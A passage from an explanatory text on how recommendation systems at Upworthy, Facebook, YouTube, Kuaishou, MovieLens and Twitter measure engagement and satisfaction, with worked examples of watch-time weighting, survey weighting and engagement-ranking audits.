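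The two sides also disagree about remedies. Britain's competition regulator has proposed giving publishers more control over whether Google can use their content in overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would bring many visitors back, because an overview reduces clicks on other results whether or not it includes a particular publisher's content. In their data, only about 8% of clicks were on links inside the overviews, so paying publishers for each citation would not replace the chance to win subscribers. If publishers instead withhold their work or stop producing it, the AI answers may get worse for searchers too, which a two-week experiment would not show.

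## Upworthy headlines and YouTube watch time

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 to spread stories through social media, ran A/B tests in which the story stayed the same and the headline changed. Everyone who clicked reached the same page, so any difference in clicks beyond chance came from the headline. People click before they see the content, so a click can only reflect how the content was presented. In the same years, Facebook and YouTube began measuring what people did after clicking, above all how long they stayed.

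### One story, several headlines

Upworthy's editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story. They tested the most promising ones by showing each visitor one at random. For a story about a little girl and five cartoons, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" (the slip is Upworthy's) had a click-through rate of 1.10%. A headline in which the editors described her remarks about the cartoons as "incredibly troubling" had 0.66%. The winner was vaguer, mentioning neither the girl nor the cartoons, but vaguer headlines didn't always do better. For another story, the editors asked readers in one headline to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss. That headline had a rate of 0.92%, while one about supporting the troops had 0.21%.

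Both examples come from Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. A single test like these proves little, because luck could produce the difference. The average headline in their data had about 3,800 impressions, so click rates of 1.10% and 0.66% would mean about 42 clicks against 25. The researchers therefore pooled 22,743 tests, with about 105,000 headlines, 370 million impressions and 5.7 million clicks. Dropping tests with only one headline and merging duplicates left 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines. They had used a smaller sample to register their hypotheses before receiving the main data, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

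The researchers used a dictionary of positive and negative words to measure the share of each in every headline. They then used a regression to estimate how those shares related to clicks, giving each test its own baseline so that they would not mistake a story's appeal for the effect of the words in its headline. They also controlled for the headline's length and complexity, and for the date.

In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. From the average rate of 1.39%, one negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 impressions. That effect is small for any one reader, but a publisher that tests every headline will keep picking up such gains. Negative words increased clicks even though Upworthy had branded itself as a positive outlet.

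The dictionary is crude. It counted "kind" as positive in the headline phrase "kind of important", and the second most common positive word was "pretty". Such errors probably obscure the effect more than they create it, and two other dictionaries gave similar results. Another problem is that Upworthy randomized whole headlines rather than individual words. An editor who wrote "crushed" may have changed the rest of the sentence too, so the tests are stronger evidence about whole headlines than about negative words.

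Some of the wording that affected clicks had little to do with the story. Matias (2024) reports that another team compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found more clicks on headlines with "I", "she", "they" or an indefinite article, and fewer on those with "we".

Among negative words, those expressing sadness raised clicks slightly, while those expressing fear lowered them, against the researchers' prediction. The result for anger was inconclusive. Earlier work had linked anger and fear to sharing, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people share in public but click in private. If so, a feed that rewards replies will favour different kinds of negative content from one that rewards clicks.

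Matias, who helped publish the archive, says a scientist noticed that some tests had shown some headlines more often than others. The likely cause of this fault was a cache, a server that stores copies of a page to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have shown everyone the same headline until the copy expired, then shown everyone the next one. The fault may have affected the 22% of tests run between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. When Robertson and colleagues left out these tests, their findings were nearly identical.

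The tests recorded only clicks, and Robertson and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about how readers felt.

### Facebook's definition of clickbait

Facebook announced measures against such headlines in August 2014. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that urges people to click for more without telling them much about what they will find. This definition is about missing information, so it overlaps only partly with misleading headlines, which can be detailed but false, and with the negative headlines in the Upworthy study, which can be fair.

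Such posts drew many clicks, which moved them up the feed. Yet in a Facebook survey, people 80% of the time preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. A reader may resent a headline for hiding the answer and still click, because clicking is the only way to get it.

Facebook used two signals to identify clickbait. One was how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking a link, since coming straight back suggested that they hadn't found what they wanted. The other was the ratio of clicks to likes, comments and shares. If many people clicked on a story but few reacted to it, Facebook took this as a sign that the story had disappointed them.

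Both signals can count against good articles. Digiday objected at the time that the first signal might hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently, because a reader who gets the result of a vote in ten seconds comes back as quickly as one who was tricked. The second hurts articles people read but would rather not discuss, such as advice on debt or an embarrassing illness. In 2016 Facebook also began predicting how long each person would spend on an article after clicking (Fortune, 2016).

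### YouTube's switch from views to watch time

YouTube had made a similar change two years before Facebook's announcement. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) explained that the site had been choosing suggestions by the number of clicks they received. It compared this to recommending a television programme because many people had flipped past it while changing channels. YouTube said that thumbnails and titles could give a poor idea of a video, and that time watched had proved one of the best indicators of engagement. From the following week, it would give time watched more weight than clicks, though clicks would still count.

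A further post that year gave the commercial reasons. YouTube said its viewers watched over four billion hours a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day, so there was plenty of room to grow. More viewing also meant more revenue for creators. The old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks and then lost their viewers, and the post gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. The new one would favour videos that increased total viewing, including whatever the person watched next. The whole change depends on YouTube's assumption that people who watched for longer were happier with what they had found.

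YouTube had warned video makers that view counts would fall. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that views had been sliding since January and were back to about the level of a year earlier. The average viewing time per video rose from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes, about 17%.

YouTube said that viewing time across the site rose immediately, while Softpedia reported that total time on the site had fallen. Either could be right, because with 17% more minutes per view, total viewing would still fall if views dropped by more than about 14%. The figures may also cover different periods. Later that year, YouTube extended the new target to its search results, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* repeats the company's claim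 that watch time then grew by 50% a year. That growth is weak evidence of the new target's effect, because there is no comparison with a YouTube that kept the old one.

### Weighting each click by the minutes watched

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube built watch time into its ranking model. The reason, as quoted in The Morning Paper's blog summary *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), is that ranking by click-through rate often promotes "deceptive videos that the user does not complete". The paper thus defines clickbait by what viewers do after clicking, whereas Facebook defines it by wording.

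Their model predicts minutes with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression works with odds, the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click. A click probability of 0.08 corresponds to odds of 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087. In ordinary training, every impression counts once. If a video has *N* impressions with identical model inputs, and *k* of them end in a click, the best estimate of the odds is *k*/(*N* − *k*).

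YouTube's change was to count each clicked impression *T* times, where *T* is the time that person spent watching, and each unclicked impression once. With the measure of error from the first section, the total error becomes

−Σ*T* × ln *p* − (*N* − *k*) × ln(1 − *p*),

where Σ*T* is all the time watched. The error is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when

Σ*T*/*p* = (*N* − *k*)/(1 − *p*), so *p*/(1 − *p*) = Σ*T*/(*N* − *k*).

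Dividing the top and bottom of the last fraction by *N* gives

odds = (Σ*T*/*N*) / (1 − *k*/*N*) = watch time per impression / (1 − click-through rate).

When few impressions end in a click, the divisor is close to 1 and the odds are approximately the expected watch time per impression. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, put YouTube's click-through rate at around 1%. At that rate, the odds are about 1% higher than the expected watch time. YouTube ranks videos by these odds, and the *p* inside the model is no longer the probability of a click.

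Take two videos with 1,000 impressions each.

| | Video A | Video B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks | 80 | 50 |
| Minutes watched per click | 1 | 4 |
| Odds with every click counted once | 80/920 = 0.087 | 50/950 = 0.053 |
| Odds with clicks weighted by minutes | 80/920 = 0.087 | 200/950 = 0.211 |
| True minutes per impression | 0.080 | 0.200 |

Video A ranks first when every click counts the same, but weighting clicks by minutes watched puts video B first. A's viewers would have to watch for 2.5 minutes on average for the two videos to tie on true minutes per impression. The weighted odds would tie at about 2.4 minutes, because this approximation overstates minutes per impression more for the video with more clicks.

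This overestimate grows quickly when clicks are common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* includes a simulation in which half of all impressions end in a click, and there the true average is 6.3 but the odds are 12.6. The error matters less if all videos have similar click-through rates, because it then inflates every score by about the same factor and doesn't change their ranking.

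Feeds that fill the screen and play videos automatically have no clicks to weight. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the method to Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, they treated a view as a "click" if it lasted longer than 60% of views. This made 40% of views positive, far too many for the approximation, so they multiplied the odds by the predicted probability of a shorter view to cancel the divisor.

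An average also doesn't show how watch time varied between viewers. Video B would have the same odds if ten people had watched for 20 minutes and the other 40 had left immediately, though that pattern suggests a few devoted viewers and a misleading title. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes the field's move from predicting one number towards predicting the whole distribution of watch times, which would distinguish the two cases.

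Since December 2025, YouTube has let video makers test several titles on one video, much as Upworthy tested headlines. PPC Land reports that YouTube picks the winner by watch time per impression, so extra clicks from people who leave after a few seconds help a title very little. A title can still win by drawing people who keep watching but are annoyed.

### Longer videos and the length correction

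Minutes per impression equal the click-through rate times the average minutes per click. Ranking videos this way matches ranking them by satisfied viewers per impression only if the average minutes per click rise and fall with the share of viewers who end up satisfied. Differences in video length alone can prevent that. Suppose 50 people watch a two-minute video on fixing a dripping tap, and all of them fix their taps. Another 50 give up on a 20-minute video after six minutes, having learned nothing. The second video gets 300 minutes of watch time, and the first gets 100.

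In 2012 YouTube told video makers that stretching their videos wouldn't necessarily help, because holding people's attention for longer is harder. Data from the video app Kuaishou suggest that this difficulty only partly offsets the advantage of length. In a sample of more than 20 billion views, Zhan and colleagues found that watch time rose with a video's length, and over 11 months a growing share of the app's impressions went to longer videos. They attribute the shift to the goal of maximizing watch time. Long videos collect more seconds, so the system learns to show more of them and then trains on the resulting data. That is plausible, but the shift could also have happened because people came to want longer videos or because uploads changed.

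Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, said in September 2026 that people watching on televisions want longer videos and that the recommendations follow that demand. PPC Land points out that he gave no data, and that outsiders can't separate the effect of demand from that of the company's design decisions.

Ranking videos by the share watched overcorrects for length and favors short videos. If someone watches all of a 15-second clip and 40 seconds of a five-minute video, the clip scores 100% and the longer video 13%. A creator can also raise the percentage by shortening the video. Zhan and colleagues instead compare each view with other views of videos of similar length. In this invented example, the 15-second view might be longer than 80% of the views of such clips, and the 40-second view longer than only 30% of the views of five-minute videos. The model learns to predict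 these percentiles, so the clip counts as the stronger sign of interest.

Before ranking, however, the system converts each predicted percentile back into seconds for a video of that length. The clip returns to 15 seconds and the longer video to 40, so the longer video still ranks first. Zhan and colleagues intend this, because they regard it as natural that long videos hold people for longer. They want to remove only the distortion caused by showing long videos more often. The correction therefore makes forecasts of watch time more accurate, but long videos still gain when watch time is the goal.

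They tested it on 5% of Kuaishou's users, more than 15 million people, for 24 hours. It raised total watch time by 0.746% compared with a model that predicted seconds directly. They say a typical improvement is around 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments showed no statistically significant change. People watched more, but there was no other sign that they liked the videos more, and one day is too short to learn whether they came back more often.

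When someone plays a 15-second clip to the end, the log also gives only a minimum for how long they would have stayed, because they could not have watched longer without replaying it. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (Haiyuan Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating how long the person would have watched if the video had been long enough, and converting that estimate into a measure of interest. This comes closer to removing the advantage of length. The method improved recommendations on three datasets and in a live test, but logs cannot confirm how long a person would have watched a longer version of a clip.

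### Time that viewers don't value

Even with a perfect correction for video length, watch time would not show whether anyone was paying attention. A player counts the minutes a video runs, whether the person is watching, cooking or asleep. Sometimes that is fair, since people often put on music while they do something else. But a film that plays to an empty room counts as much as one that someone watches closely.

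A video can also hold someone's attention without being welcome. Someone may watch clip after clip late into the night and wish they had gone to bed, or sit through a speech because it makes them furious, much as people engage with hostile political posts they would rather not see. Weighted regression counts this viewing as a success, and gives it more weight than a short video that answered a question. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube said the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By then, the company was working on a measure of "quality watch time" but hadn't decided how it would work.

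Beaupré now concedes part of the objection. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," he said in the 2026 interview, and he described a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. A maker who can no longer profit from a misleading title, because viewers soon leave, can still profit by keeping them waiting, which wastes more of their time. YouTube says that it uses no single measure and that the weight of each signal varies with the person and the device. It also asks viewers to rate videos, and it counts only time spent on videos they give four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

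### X's turn to reading time

In October 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would focus more on reading, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. He described two new models. The ranking model predicts more accurately how long each person will spend viewing a post. X trained the retrieval model, which gathers candidate posts before ranking, to find posts that people read from beginning to end.

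The first is a refinement, since X's published formula already included a weight for lingering over a post. The second may matter more, because a post that the retrieval step leaves out gets no impressions.

The two targets favour different lengths. A long thread can collect more seconds than a one-line joke, but people are more likely to reach the end of the joke. Used together, the targets might favour long posts that still hold their readers, which would be an improvement on both counts. But that depends on how X combines them, and X hasn't disclosed how much influence either model has compared with likes, replies and reposts, or how it will treat posts of different lengths. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X also hasn't said whether all users have the changes yet.

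Finishing a post is probably better evidence than opening it, because the reader has seen what it contains and kept going. But people may also read an outrageous claim to the end in disbelief. Musk also posted a chart of the seconds people actively spend on X each day and said the figure was growing exponentially. Nobody outside the company has verified the chart, and he gave no evidence that the new models caused any of the growth. Even a verified rise would be ambiguous, like the extra searches at Bing, because people also spend longer on a feed when they have to scroll further to find something worth reading.

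## Facebook Reels: asking viewers what they wanted

Watch time can't show whether someone was glad to have watched, so video services have begun to ask viewers. Facebook does this in Reels, its feed of short videos. Meta's engineering post *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (14 January 2026) describes how the company uses answers from a small number of viewers to change what everyone sees.

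### One question and a model that predicts the answers

Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and puts a single question in the feed: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The company collects thousands of answers a day, but that is so few for a service of this size that almost every pairing of a viewer and a video has no answer.

Meta reduced the survey answers to two categories and trained a small model to predict the probability of the favourable one. The small model's inputs are the main ranking model's predictions of what a viewer will do with a video, together with features describing the viewer's behaviour and the video's content. If people who watch prank videos to the end without liking them tend to answer 1 or 2, the small model can give a low score to a prank video that the main model predicts a viewer will finish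 but not like, even if that viewer has never answered a survey. A few thousand answers a day would hardly be enough to train a large ranking model from scratch, but they are enough to train a small model that uses the large one's predictions.

The new survey score affects the ranking at two stages. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a lightweight model first narrows the candidates to roughly 10 to 100 reels, and other models then make the predictions that determine their order. The survey score is an extra input to the final formula, where it gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. Facebook also uses the score earlier, to update its profile of each viewer's interests and to train the models that gather candidates. Otherwise, a niche video that a viewer would love might never reach the final ranking.

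### What rose from 48.3%

The survey-trained model guessed viewers' interests with an accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 59.5% for the rule that Facebook had used before. Accuracy here is the share of all guesses that agreed with the viewer's answer. Precision, the share of videos counted as a match that viewers agreed were matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of true matches that each method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Social Media Today reported that Meta had raised its recommendations' alignment with users' true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%, but this compares the old rule's precision with the new model's accuracy.

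We can calculate from these three measures that about 39% of the answers counted as a match, and then work out what happened in every 1,000 cases.

| Guess and viewer's answer | Old rule | Survey-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessed a match, viewer agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Guessed a match, viewer disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Guessed no match, viewer reported a match | 215 | 133 |
| Guessed no match, viewer agreed | 416 | 456 |

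Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The new model is a real improvement, but part of the gain reflects how weak the old rule was. More than a third of the videos that the new model classifies as matches are not matches, according to the viewers.

These figures measure how well a model predicts survey answers, not the share of recommended reels that suit the viewer. A model trained on survey answers should predict them better than a rule that wasn't. The live A/B test, which had over 10 million users, is more informative. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are the company's own figures, and the post doesn't give the length of the test or any margins of error.

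### Who answers, and which question

Meta weighted the answers to correct for sampling and non-response. The post doesn't explain how, but *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the company, describes a method for similar surveys. The researchers estimated each person's probability of answering from characteristics such as age, region, activity and time on the platform, then used weights to make the people who answered resemble the people who were asked. Propensity weighting for search clicks works the same way, but uses the chance of looking instead of the chance of answering.

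Suppose a service puts its question to 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional ones.

| | Frequent users | Occasional users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability of answering | 4% | 1% |
| Answers | 40 | 10 |
| Favourable answers | 30 | 4 |
| Favourable answers after weighting | 750 | 400 |

The raw answers are 68% favourable (34 out of 50). Counting each frequent user's answer 25 times and each occasional user's 100 times lowers the figure to 57.5% (1,150 out of 2,000).

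The correction works only if, within each group, those who answer feel the same about the video as those who don't, and they may not. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, mostly from Google, report a response rate of about 2% on a large commercial platform, with most answers towards the top of the scale. They suggest that people tend to respond when they find something highly satisfying. If half of all viewers are pleased, and pleased viewers are four times as likely to answer as the rest, 80% of the answers will be favourable. Weighting by age or region can't remove that bias, because it exists among people of the same age in the same region.

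The wording of the question matters too. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One was the Reels question about interests, another asked whether the video had been worth the viewer's time, and the third asked how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the third had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time and 0.58 with answers about interests, though these values are best read as approximate because the printed confidence intervals don't contain them. Answers about returning were closer to those about time on subjects such as learning and DIY, and closer to those about interests on celebrities and fashion.

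The researchers favoured the question about returning because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. That makes it useful to a company that wants people to come back, but less useful as an independent check on whether they should, since someone who wishes she could give up the app might truthfully answer "very likely".

### Ratings against actions on MovieLens

Meta's test added survey answers to a system that already used behaviour. Zhao, Harper and colleagues (*Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, 2018) more directly compared training on users' stated preferences with training on their behaviour. They used MovieLens, a film recommendation site where people spend much of their time rating films. They randomly assigned 1,508 volunteers to six recommenders, about 250 to each, and followed them for a month.

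One recommender learned to predict star ratings. Another used the same kind of model to predict whether a user would take a positive action, which meant opening a film's details, adding it to a wishlist or rating it at least four stars. Negative actions were ratings of 3.5 stars or less and clicks on "not interested". The explore pages in the table are longer lists that users could browse beyond the front page.

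| | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Explore-page views per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Explore-page views with a negative action | 17.5% | 33.0% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 |

Every difference except the last was statistically significant. Training on actions doubled the rate of positive actions on the front page but also multiplied the rate of negative ones by about 2.6. A company that counted only total activity would have considered this a clear success. People also browsed far more, and across the experiment those who browsed more tended to be less satisfied. This is only a correlation, but it fits the Bing case, where people searched more because they weren't finding what they wanted.

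Average satisfaction was slightly higher among people whose recommender was trained on actions, so the survey is not evidence that this training made people unhappier. With only about 60 answers per question for each recommender, though, it could have missed a moderate change in either direction. The two kinds of feedback also overlapped, since a high rating counted as a positive action. Zhao and colleagues cite an argument by Netflix engineers that ranking by predicted ratings can leave out titles that members want to watch but wouldn't rate highly.

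A third recommender combined the two predictions, using the LinUCB algorithm that Yahoo used to learn how much weight to give each. It kept the gains on the front page without significantly increasing explore-page browsing, though satisfaction again didn't differ significantly. A fourth optimized for the chance that a user would return within a week. It didn't bring people back more often, and its satisfaction score of 2.62 was the lowest of the six, though that difference could be due to chance.

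### One answer in ten thousand views

Kuaishou goes beyond collecting occasional ratings by continuously training its ranking model on questionnaire answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small panel below the video that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". The panel appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers.

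If the app simply added these answers to its training data, a million records of behaviour would outweigh them, so the system learns in three parts.

1. The main model learns from behaviour, as before.
2. A small added network learns from the answers. It compares a video that received "satisfied" with one that received "dissatisfied", and its error is −ln σ(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻). Here *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are its scores for the two videos, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The error is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the satisfying video is two points ahead, and 2.13 if it is two points behind.
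3. Another error term pushes the main model to favour the satisfying video, using the strength of the small network's preference as a reference. The method comes from direct preference optimization, which developers use to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

The second part can't change the main model's parameters, so a few answers can't destabilize it. Facebook ranks the videos people see using only the main model's score.

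Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days in two parts of the app.

| Change compared with the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

The changes are small, but all are improvements. That is more encouraging than Kuaishou's earlier correction for video length, which raised watch time without a detectable change in likes or shares.

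The questionnaire, though, appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so it collects no answers about videos that people reject at once. The surveys by Bakhshi and colleagues also covered skipped videos. To check that the questionnaire's answers were valid, the Kuaishou team showed that viewers liked and watched "satisfied" videos more than usual. This suggests that people weren't answering at random, but if the answers matched behaviour perfectly, the questionnaire would add no information beyond what behaviour already shows.

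Christakopoulou and colleagues have better evidence that viewers' answers add information to engagement data. Among more than two million rated items, satisfaction varied widely even when people had finished the same share of an item. Their system predicts the probability that a viewer is satisfied and multiplies the engagement reward by it. If the probability is below 0.75, the reward is zero.

If one video holds a viewer for ten minutes with a 60% chance of satisfying her, and another holds her for four minutes with a 90% chance, multiplying minutes by the chance of satisfaction gives scores of 6 and 3.6. The first video still ranks higher, assuming the reward for engagement is the number of minutes watched. With the cut-off, the scores are 0 and 3.6. In live tests, multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. The version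 with the cut-off reduced unsatisfying engagement by 0.93% and increased satisfying engagement by 0.23% over more than a month.

Those two figures depend on another model's predictions of survey answers, because there were too few real answers to measure the effect precisely. A system could in principle score well by exploiting errors that this model shares with the one that predicts satisfaction for the reward. Dislikes also fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%, which is reassuring because the model used for the reward relied on neither signal.

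### Watching what one doesn't want

People sometimes click on an item out of curiosity and end up annoyed. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use "tolerance" to mean continuing with an item despite realizing that it isn't interesting to you. Their two surveys on CSDN, a Chinese website for software developers, yielded 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses.

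About 90% agreed that opening a product page without buying the product or saving it for later implies a lack of real interest, and 88% said the same of skimming a video or watching much less of it than usual. When people had spent considerable time on something and then found they weren't interested, 59% felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time. 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform where this kept happening.

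These percentages deserve as much suspicion as a click-through rate. The respondents were mostly technically minded people who chose to take part. Several questions described the problem and then asked whether the expected conclusion followed, which encourages people to say yes. It is also easier to say one would leave a platform than to leave it and give up whatever else it offers.

Zou and colleagues therefore also looked at behaviour. On the shopping site Taobao, people with more product clicks that led to no further action in one week were more likely to be less active the next. But someone who clicks on unusually many products in one week will have many such clicks, and will probably click less the following week however she felt about them. On Kuaishou, they counted a view as tolerance if the person watched a smaller share of the video than her own average. By that definition, nearly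 everyone has some tolerance, and watching a whole video and regretting it doesn't count.

Their experiment on a Chinese streaming service is stronger. The existing system had treated every click as a success. The researchers counted a click as a success only if the person then watched more than their usual share. In one test they treated all other clicks as failures, and in another they treated them as weak successes, giving a click less weight the sooner the viewer stopped watching. Each of the four treatment groups had 80,000 users. Over a week, next-day retention rose by an average of 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in the other, while time spent fell.

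Zou and colleagues interpret this as less wasted time, and the rise in people coming back supports that interpretation. But nobody asked the users whether they had wasted less time, and a week is a short test. Still, the result shows that a service can keep more of its users while they watch less, which maximizing watch time would never have revealed.

### Stated interests beside clicks

Asking people for their interests in advance avoids interrupting them, but their answers describe only part of what they later open. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared users' selected interests with their clicks in a mobile news app over the first six months of 2026. For 77.22% of 698 users, the category they clicked on most was among the interests they had selected. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, since swapping the selections between users still gave a match for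 61.54%.

Park also compared the categories each user selected with the three she clicked most, dividing the number of categories in both lists by the number in at least one. The average was 0.228, compared with 0.161 when selections were swapped between users. The average was low partly because of how the score is calculated. A user who selected eight categories could score at most 3/8, or 0.375, even if they included all three of her most-clicked ones. Another reason is that many users clicked very little. Among those with at least ten clicks, the average was 0.310.

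Stated interests are informative but leave out a lot, and clicks aren't necessarily a more accurate record. About 65% of the clicks came through headline sections, where people open whatever is prominent that day. Clicks through the category pages matched people's profiles better than clicks on headlines did. The app also kept only the latest version of each profile, so some people may have changed their selections after clicking.

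People's selections and ratings can also give a flattering picture of them. Someone may tick "science" because she would like to be someone who reads about it, then spend the evening on celebrity news. Neither her selections nor her clicks are enough to determine which of the two a service should follow, and the answer may differ between a recipe site and a gambling app.

Questions about single videos also can't show whether a viewer regrets the whole session. She might give four stars to each of 60 short videos and still regret the hour they took. A model trained on her answers would recommend another good video, because she was never asked whether she wanted to stop. Return visits reflect some of this regret, but people who regret a visit can still come back out of habit. A survey about the whole session would measure regret more directly, though it wouldn't show after which video she would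 have preferred to stop.

### Telling Facebook in words

A fixed question lets people answer only what the company thought to ask. Facebook has also long offered buttons. In describing its "Show More" and "Show Less" controls, Meta (2022) noted that people sometimes like a post and then ask for fewer posts like it. A person might like a friend's announcement of a new baby without wanting to see more posts about babies.

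Meta has also announced "Your algorithm", which lets people add and manage the topics they want in Feed and Reels. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask a follow-up question, which they can answer in their own words. Large language models interpret the text, and the recommendations change within the same session.

Free text can express things that a click or a five-point scale can't. A viewer can ask for woodworking without the product reviews, or for fewer videos about an illness she has just recovered from. She can also ask for a topic before Facebook has shown her anything about it, which avoids exposure bias. But she has to know what she wants and bother to write it down, so the instructions will probably come from an even smaller and more motivated group than the survey answers do. The language model may also misinterpret the instructions,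 for instance by removing all news when someone asks for fewer arguments about politics.

Meta says it combines the written requests with the record of what people watch and like, but its announcement doesn't explain which prevails when someone asks for less of something and keeps watching it. The announcement also gives no test results, so there is no evidence yet that people who use the feature end up happier with their feeds.

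## The Twitter audit: engagement against stated preference

Facebook and Kuaishou surveyed viewers of their own feeds, and outsiders cannot check the results. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied Twitter, now X, from outside the company. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked posts by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first, so judged by their behaviour, they preferred the ranked feed. When the researchers asked people about individual posts, the ranked feed scored only slightly higher overall, and its political posts scored lower than those in the unranked feed.

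### Two feeds for the same person

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts in their ranked feed while an overlay kept them from reading the posts. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed, as shown in Twitter's alternative, reverse-chronological feed. On average, 2.35 posts appeared in both lists, which left about 18 different posts to rate. People rated the posts from both feeds in a single random order. They could take part up to four times, and the final dataset has 1,730 sets of ratings.

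For each post, people judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author was, and how strongly they felt the same emotions after reading it. If they considered the post political, they also said which way it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent".

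Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that could be because people choose to follow emotional accounts. Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person at the same moment, so a taste for angry accounts would show up in both. Some of the differences may still come from a wider choice of posts rather than from ranking, because Twitter's ranked feed could include posts from accounts the person didn't follow.

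### What engagement ranking changed

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and every difference in the table is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Scale | Change in points | Change in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisanship of the post | 0 to 2 | +0.051 | +0.24 |
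| Author hostile to the other side | 0 or 1 | +0.031 | +0.24 |
| Anger the author expressed | 0 to 4 | +0.188 | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0 to 4 | +0.107 | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | −2 to 2 | +0.015 | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −2 to 2 | −0.037 | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like it, all posts | −1 to 1 | +0.023 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like it, political posts only | −1 to 1 | −0.065 | −0.18 |

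The standard deviations measure how much people's chronological feeds differ from one another. If those differences followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 would move a feed with a typical amount of anger above about 68% of other people's chronological feeds, and an increase of 0.24 would move it above about 59%. The changes are smaller in absolute terms than they may sound. For example, posts hostile to the other side made up 8.5% of the chronological feed and 11.6% of the ranked one.

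The ranked feed made people feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because companies choose rankings that keep users coming back. Of the five main hypotheses, only this one failed. Anger stood out most among political posts, where post authors' anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to what users want. The rise of 0.023 points is equivalent to one post in 43 moving up a step, from "indifferent" to "yes", which is a very small gain for a system meant to find posts people want. The fall among political posts is equivalent to one in 15 moving down a step. Engagement ranking therefore seems to have been slightly better than no ranking at finding posts users wanted in general, but worse at finding political posts they wanted.

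### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same ratings. They gave each post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed was bound to do better on stated preference, because they used it to choose the posts. They wanted to learn what else would change.

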